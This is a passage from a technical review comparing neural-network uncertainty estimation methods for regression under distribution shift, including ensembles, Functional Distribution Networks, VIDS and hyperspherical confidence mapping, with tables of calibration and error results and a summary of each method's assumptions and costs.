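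The other shifts were milder. For temperature forecasts at another weather station, the calibration error was 0.23 for Density-Regression, 0.25 for the ensemble and 0.58 for the single head, but the ensemble had the better NLL (−2.44 compared with −2.16). For models trained on red wine and tested on white, the three methods had similar calibration errors (0.43, 0.44 and 0.49). Density-Regression's main advantage over an ensemble is therefore that it is smaller and faster at prediction. Bui and Liu report about a quarter of the model size and a fifth of the prediction time, although training takes longer than for a single Gaussian head.

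### Functional Distribution Networks

In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, Haq (2026) makes the network's weights random, with a distribution that depends on the input. Small networks called hypernetworks output a mean and a variance for every weight. Sampling the weights repeatedly gives a spread of predictions, which should widen on unfamiliar inputs. A penalty pulls the weight distributions towards a standard Gaussian. One version gives every hypernetwork the original input, and the other, LP-FDN, gives each hypernetwork the previous layer's output.

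Haq tested the models on three artificial curves, outside the training interval. For three real datasets, Haq trained them on inputs from the middle 60% of one feature, such as the air temperature at a power plant, and tested them on inputs from the extremes. Every model used the same fixed noise variance, so the comparison concerns only the epistemic term.

The paper's main calibration check compares the predicted variance with the average squared distance between sampled predictions and the target. But that distance is equal to the predicted variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction. A model with an enormous variance will therefore appear to match its errors almost perfectly. Subtracting the variance leaves the squared error of the mean, which is the fairer comparison. The table shows how much each quantity rose from familiar to shifted inputs:

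| Task | Ensemble: variance | Ensemble: squared error of mean | LP-FDN: variance | LP-FDN: squared error of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2.6 | 8.7 | 6,307 | 223 |
| Sine | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3,170 | 192 |
| Quadratic | 0.5 | 306 | 2,547 | 963 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Power plant | 0.002 | 0.069 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Building energy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.8 | −0.6 |

The ensemble's weakness is clearest on the quadratic and power plant tasks, where its members made similar errors and its variance hardly changed. LP-FDN raised its variance on every task, but usually by far too much. On the step function, which takes only the values 0 and 1, the variance rose by more than 6,000. On the building data, it rose by 6.8 although the mean became slightly more accurate.

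The CRPS, which penalises both kinds of mistake, rose less for the ensemble on four of the six tasks. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because Haq trained each of its ten members for a tenth as many passes through the data as the other models, to equalise the number of updates. LP-FDN's variance is therefore better evidence of a shift than of the size of the error.

### Adapting the weights to the test input

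An ordinary Bayesian neural network uses the same distribution over weights for every new input. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) propose VIDS, which instead uses a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the new input, but doesn't require the new input's target. An inference network takes the new input's features and a summary of the training features, and outputs a Gaussian over the weights of the final layer.

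To train it without shifted data, they draw many small random samples from the training set and treat each as a test set. A sample of 20 bus trips might by chance contain mostly night trips. The loss penalizes uneven performance across these samples.

They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the real test distribution. The basic result assumes that test inputs fall only where there are training inputs, so it covers a change in the proportion of night trips but not the first snowstorm. The bound on the number of samples grows exponentially as the required match gets closer. Their artificial regression test used 30 samples.

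That test went beyond the assumption. Slavutsky and Blei trained on x between 0 and 0.5 and tested on x between 0 and 1, with noise that grew with x. VIDS had an RMSE of 0.068, compared with 0.081 for DUL (a method based on the density of each layer's inputs), 0.110 for DUE and 0.488 for SNGP. They report that only VIDS reproduced the growth of the noise, and they show this in plots rather than with coverage or NLL.

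The VIDS experiments used three real regression datasets, each with its inputs split into two clusters. Most training examples came from one cluster and most test examples from the other. VIDS had the lowest RMSE or close to it on all three datasets. RMSE measures only the accuracy of the mean, so these results don't show whether the variance was calibrated or could detect the shift. The baselines did not include an ensemble.

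### Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, replace the Gaussian head altogether. Their network predicts a list of targets as a length R times a direction d. True directions have length one, but the average of different directions is shorter. Two directions 60° apart, for example, average to a length of 0.87. A network that is unsure of the direction should therefore output a d whose length differs from one, and the uncertainty score is

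u = R·| ‖d‖ − 1 |.

The score is approximately a lower bound on the error if the error in R is small compared with the error due to direction. This condition is not guaranteed under shift, and a small score does not rule out a large error.

For a single target y, the method uses the pair (y, y). All positive targets then have the same direction, so noise that never changes the sign of y can't shorten the average direction. The derivation linking the score to the noise variance assumes independent noise in each coordinate, so it doesn't cover this case.

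Choi and colleagues tested depth estimation on indoor photographs with random amounts of added noise, after rescaling every method's uncertainty on validation data. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error is 1 if ranking the predictions by either gives the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Method | Coverage at 2σ | Coverage at 3σ | Rank correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
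| Evidential regression | 92.5% | 98.8% | 0.14 | 0.124 |
| Random units switched off | 90.3% | 96.5% | 0.26 | 0.119 |
| Ensemble | 92.8% | 97.6% | 0.47 | 0.123 |
| Hyperspherical | 88.0% | 91.7% | 0.54 | 0.149 |

The hyperspherical method ranked the errors best but had the lowest coverage at 2σ and 3σ and the least accurate predictions. Another test used six tabular datasets with noise of variance 5 added to the test inputs. On two of them, the power-plant and wine data, the hyperspherical method had both the highest rank correlation and the highest RMSE. On the power-plant data, its rank correlation was 0.97 and its RMSE was 387, compared with 0.71 and 120 for the ensemble. Errors are easier to rank when some are enormous, so part of the method's lead may come from a predicted mean that is more sensitive to noise.

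### Assumptions, costs and evidence

The methods differ in what has to happen on a shifted input for the variance to rise:

| Method | What it assumes about the shift | Main cost | What the shift tests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The members' means disagree | Training and running M networks | Better calibration than one head, often still too narrow |
| Evidential regression | The evidence output falls | Four outputs and a penalty to tune | Detection at most |
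| Natural Posterior Network | Feature density falls, and the prior suits the new targets | A density model and a choice of prior | Weaker calibration than an ensemble on depth |
| Density-Regression | Feature density falls in proportion to the rise in squared error | A density model and three training stages | Calibration similar to an ensemble's |
| LP-FDN | The weight distributions widen | Hypernetworks and repeated sampling (100 samples in the tests) | Detection, with variances often far too large |
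| VIDS | The new inputs resemble some sample of the training inputs | An inference network and many simulated shifts | Accuracy of the mean |
| Hyperspherical | The predicted direction departs from length one | One network and one pass, with some loss of accuracy | Ranking of errors |

An ensemble is the natural baseline, because it needs no assumption about feature density and the newer methods have not clearly beaten it on calibration. If running several networks takes too much compute, Density-Regression has the best evidence among the methods that need less, although most of that evidence comes from one paper.

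None of these methods can respond to a change in the noise when the inputs do not change, as in the earlier roadworks example, because each ensemble member's prediction and the feature density stay the same.
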